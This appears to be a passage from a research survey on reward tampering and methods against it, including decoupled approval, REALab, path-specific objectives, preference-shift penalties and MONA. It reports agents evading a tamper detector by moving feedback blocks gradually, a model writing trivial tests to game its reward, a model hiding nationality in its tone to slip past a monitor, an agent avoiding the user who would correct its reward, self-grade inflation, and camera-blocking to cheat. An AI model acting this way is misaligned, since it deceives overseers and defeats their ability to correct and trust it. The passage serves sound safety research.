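The general proof is short. Let δ(s, k) be the deserved rating of query k in situation s. The action that the agent carries out leads to a new situation s′, which adds an amount c(s′) to the rating. Policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE change the parameters in proportion to

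(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) · ∇ log π(k | s),

where ∇ is the slope with respect to the parameters. On average, this equals

E[ δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s) ] + E[ c(s′) ] · E[ ∇ log π(k | s) ].

We can split the second term into a product because s′ depends on the action taken, which is independent of the query. The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all possible queries add up to 1:

Σ π(k | s) · ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

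Only the deserved ratings remain. In ordinary training the query is the action taken, so c(s′) depends on k and the split is invalid.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the rating of every action, which Uesato and colleagues think is too strong an assumption for many real settings. It fails for actions that raise only their own ratings. For example, a chatbot that convinces a reader that flattery is kindness will get better ratings for flattery but not for blunt answers. If tampering added 5 only to ratings of tampering, its average rating would be 5p, where p is how often the assistant tampers. Honest work would score higher only while p stayed below 0.2, and above that level training would make tampering increasingly common. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the method can still work if such actions start out rare enough, which fits this calculation.

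Even when the assumption holds, decoupled approval only stops the updates from favouring tampering. Tampering still raises the recorded ratings, which average 1.4 over all queries for an assistant that tampers 10 percent of the time and 4.6 for one that tampers 90 percent of the time. Engineers who kept the version with the better ratings would therefore choose the one that tampers more.

### Experiments with movable ratings

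To test such methods, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a simulated 3D world that stores feedback in objects the agent can push or throw. The distance between two blocks represents a number, such as the latest rating. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later ones.

In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 point each. It can also stand on a sensor to open a door to a large apple worth 10 points, which ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

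| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
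| Ordinary reinforcement learning, tamper-proof reward | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing long-run reward with approval of single actions. Agents trained this way no longer sought out the blocks, but they still threw any they came across on the way to the apples. Decoupling reduced tampering further. With policy gradients, tampering fell to 6 percent, the same as for the agent whose reward nobody could alter, but the score also fell by about 7 percent.

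The penalty failed even though the detector had caught all the tampering by an earlier agent. The new agent learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector.

These results depend on a very good source of approval. Uesato and colleagues computed approval with a network trained on the true rewards. Most agents trained for roughly 100 million steps, far more than people could rate, and people would also have to judge actions whose results they never saw. In a different task, the approval network itself discouraged tampering. Even agents rated on the actions they took tampered in only 1 percent of episodes, so decoupling could reduce tampering very little.

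### What ordinary logs lack

The newspaper's log contains readers' reactions to the answers the chatbot gave them. Decoupled approval needs ratings of answers that the chatbot generated separately and did not give to readers. The engineers could collect these by having the chatbot generate a second answer to each question and paying someone to rate it. That would help against tampering outside the rated text, such as an attack on the rating program. But it would not help against an answer that manipulates whoever reads it, because that answer can manipulate the rater too.

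Pooling logs from several versions creates another problem. Suppose half of the coding assistant's records come from a version that tampers 10 percent of the time and half from one that tampers 90 percent of the time. The heavy tamperer supplies most of the queries about tampering, and it also inflates far more of its ratings. In the pooled log, the ratings average

tampering: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.1

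honest work: 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × 5.5 = 1.9.

Tampering now looks better, although honest work is ahead by 1 in each version's own records. Uesato and colleagues found the same effect within a single run of Q-learning, because the policy changed as it learned. They correct this by weighting each record by 1 divided by the probability with which the policy chose that query. Here, the weighted averages are 2.5 for tampering and 3.5 for honest work, which restores the lead of 1. In a small test with two actions, Q-learning favoured the honest action more than 80 percent of the time in 98 of 100 runs with this weighting, compared with 15 without it. Engineers who want to pool decoupled logs therefore also have to store these probabilities.

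### Cutting one causal path

Another approach is to calculate the score as if one part of the world had not responded to the system. *Current-reward-function optimisation*, which Everitt and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, does this for the reward function. At time k, the agent predicts future situations Sₜ and scores them all with the reward function it has now, Θₖ, instead of the one it will have by then, Θₜ. It maximises

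Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ).

Changing the reward function cannot raise this sum directly, but it can change what the agent does later. In the grid world where the agent's initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks, an agent that accounts for this avoids the user who would correct the function, and keeps gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore also describe an agent that plans as if its current reward function would govern all its later actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so the user corrects its reward function and it gathers diamonds.

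This second design removes the incentive to alter the reward function, as long as the function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people can inspect the function, for instance, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The design also gives the agent no reason to protect its reward function from accidents. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* uses a related idea, in which an agent plans with a model of the world that is deliberately altered to suppress the incentive to manipulate updates to its reward.

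None of this protects the newspaper's readers from clickbait, because a reader's habits are part of the situation, not the reward function. A *frozen preference model* scores every visit as if the reader still had their original tastes. In the earlier example with a discount of 0.9, showing a calm reader clickbait forever would then score 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) = 3, and showing quality articles would score 5. This removes the incentive to hook the reader, but the newspaper gives up about 40 percent of the discounted clicks it could have had from that reader.

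Kenton and colleagues noted that the weak point is the source of the frozen model. When the editors chose articles at random, half of the readers who started calm were hooked at any later visit. If the engineers record only how each reader started, the click rates for later visits by "calm" readers are 0.35 for quality articles and 0.6 for clickbait, which is halfway between the 0.3 of readers who are still calm and the 0.9 of hooked readers. A model frozen with these numbers would recommend clickbait.

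*Path-specific objectives*, which Farquhar and colleagues developed, extend the idea to any part of the world that designers consider *delicate*. They use this word for things that are easy to harm on purpose and for which it is hard to write down a good reward, such as political beliefs. The agent scores an action a by

U(a, Z_ā),

where U is the total reward and Z_ā is how the delicate part Z would have developed under some default action ā.

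In their small example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10 points. If the designers mark the person's position as delicate and calculate the score as if it never changes, the short path scores nothing and the agent takes the long one. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent takes the short path. The agent responds to changes in the person's position but has no reason to cause them.

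Farquhar and colleagues show that frozen preference models, current-reward-function optimisation and decoupled approval can be seen as versions of this method with different defaults. In the simulated news site, the method reduced the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15 percent to training time.

It is hard to work out how the delicate part would have developed. For effects that last more than one step, no experiment can establish this without further assumptions, so designers usually need a good simulator. The method also assumes that a system with no incentive to change the delicate part is unlikely to harm it by accident. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this assumption could fail if the articles that most interest a reader also happen to radicalise them. A recommender could then radicalise readers without having any incentive to.

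### Penalising changes in preferences

A penalty can target the change in users' preferences, whatever caused it. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) use old logs to train a model of how those preferences develop. Before deploying a new recommender, engineers can use this model to predict its effects on users and to train the recommender in simulation.

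The training objective adds up three scores for the items that users choose. One is their engagement under the preferences that the recommender has given them. The others are the engagement they would have had with the same items under their initial preferences, and under the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose behaviour is easier to predict, and who are therefore more rewarding, when they hold certain preferences:

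| Recommender | Actual engagement | Under initial preferences | Under preferences from random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalty cost the long-run recommender about 30 percent of its engagement and raised the sum of the three scores from 6.33 to 16.05.

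These recommenders trained directly on the simulated users. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained them inside the model learned from logs, the sum was 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. The learned model still ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it estimated 7.17 for the one without the penalty, a large overestimate in the case where a warning mattered most.

The penalty doesn't remove or hide the incentive. Engagement under the changed preferences still counts, and the penalty has to outweigh it. In the clickbait example, a hooked reader who sees only clickbait clicks with probability 0.9 per visit, and would have clicked with probability 0.3 if still calm. For quality articles shown to a calm reader, both numbers are 0.5. If w is the weight on initial preferences, protecting the reader pays in the long run only when

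0.5 + 0.5w > 0.9 + 0.3w,

which means w > 2. Carroll and colleagues gave all three scores equal weight, which here would leave the reader hooked.

A heavier penalty also discourages changes people would welcome, such as a growing interest in science. And the engineers have to specify how preferences lead to choices, which they can't observe directly.

### Readers the system never reached

Random recommendations are a poor substitute for having no recommender. In the clickbait example, they leave half the readers hooked at any time. The newspaper could instead choose some readers at random and have its editors lay out their front pages for as long as the recommender is in use. Comparing these readers with the rest would measure how much the recommender had changed people, which Carroll and colleagues could only estimate with a model.

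The engineers could also train only on the clicks of this unexposed group. For a recommender that predicts the next click, this removes the incentive, even over many rounds of retraining, because the recommender's choices never affect the data. This works only if the two groups don't influence each other, for example by sharing articles. Chatbot developers would find it harder to keep a group unexposed, since people who never use a chatbot still read text that one helped to write.

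This method makes the recommender less accurate. If the newspaper trains only on the 1 percent of readers it sets aside, it loses 99 percent of its training data. The recommender also learns the tastes of people it has never influenced, so its predictions for everyone else will be worse if their tastes have changed.

Using feedback from unexposed readers offers much less protection when a recommender maximises clicks over a year. In the clickbait example, only the editors had influenced the readers in the log, but Q-learning still learned from that log how to hook people.

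### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* removes the long-run reward. Each action earns only its immediate reward and the approval of an overseer who judges whether the action will help later. *MONA* tested this method on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in two tasks of two steps each, and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning that used the same rewards.

In one task, the model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. Another language model rewards the tests for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also reinforces the way the model wrote them. The model learned to write correct but trivial tests, so it received high rewards for code that did badly on better, hidden tests. On average over ten runs, the model trained with MONA received less recorded reward but wrote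 better code.

In the other task, the model summarises a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decides from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in its tone. It described the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality rarely flagged the summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's stayed the same.

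The approval must depend on what the overseer expects to happen, not on what does happen. In a further test, the researchers based approval on the decision that a separate, frozen model made after reading each summary. The trained model again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because this led the frozen model to make decisions that earned higher reward.

MONA removes the incentive to set up later rewards, but not the incentive to use tricks that work in one step. A chatbot would have no reason to make a reader dependent on it to get likes next month, but if likes are its immediate reward, it would still be rewarded for a flattering answer that earns one today. An agent would also still be rewarded for persuading the overseer that a bad action is good. Engineers who chose between finished versions by total recorded reward would again favour the trivial tests.

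The overseer also has to be independent of the system. Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested systems without this independence by training two small language models to grade their own work. When Llama-3.1-8B's grades for its summaries served as its reward, the reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of the summaries stayed at about 0.05. With an external reward, quality was about 0.20. On summaries, self-grades exceeded quality by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they had no effect on it. Making the reward independent of the grades therefore removed the incentive to inflate them, but some overconfidence remained.

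Independent approval is expensive, so developers will want to train a model to provide it. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this in a small grid world from the original MONA work. The agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and be rewarded for two. In the original data, agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning cheated this way in 91.5 percent of episodes, while agents trained with MONA and perfect approval behaved as intended in 99.9 percent. Heath replaced the perfect approval with two classifiers that estimate how likely an action is to be part of intended behaviour and of cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time.

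That run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. An agent that can barely do the task has little chance to cheat, and Heath accepts that longer training could bring back either the skill or the cheating. The classifiers also need to be trained on examples of cheating, whereas the original method was meant to work even when the overseer cannot recognise cheating.

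Even with perfect approval, an agent trained with MONA doesn't learn good strategies that its overseer fails to understand. The MONA paper gives the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. In 2025 the paper advised against using the method on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and correct cheating by those systems. It proposed the method for later systems whose plans people can no longer judge.
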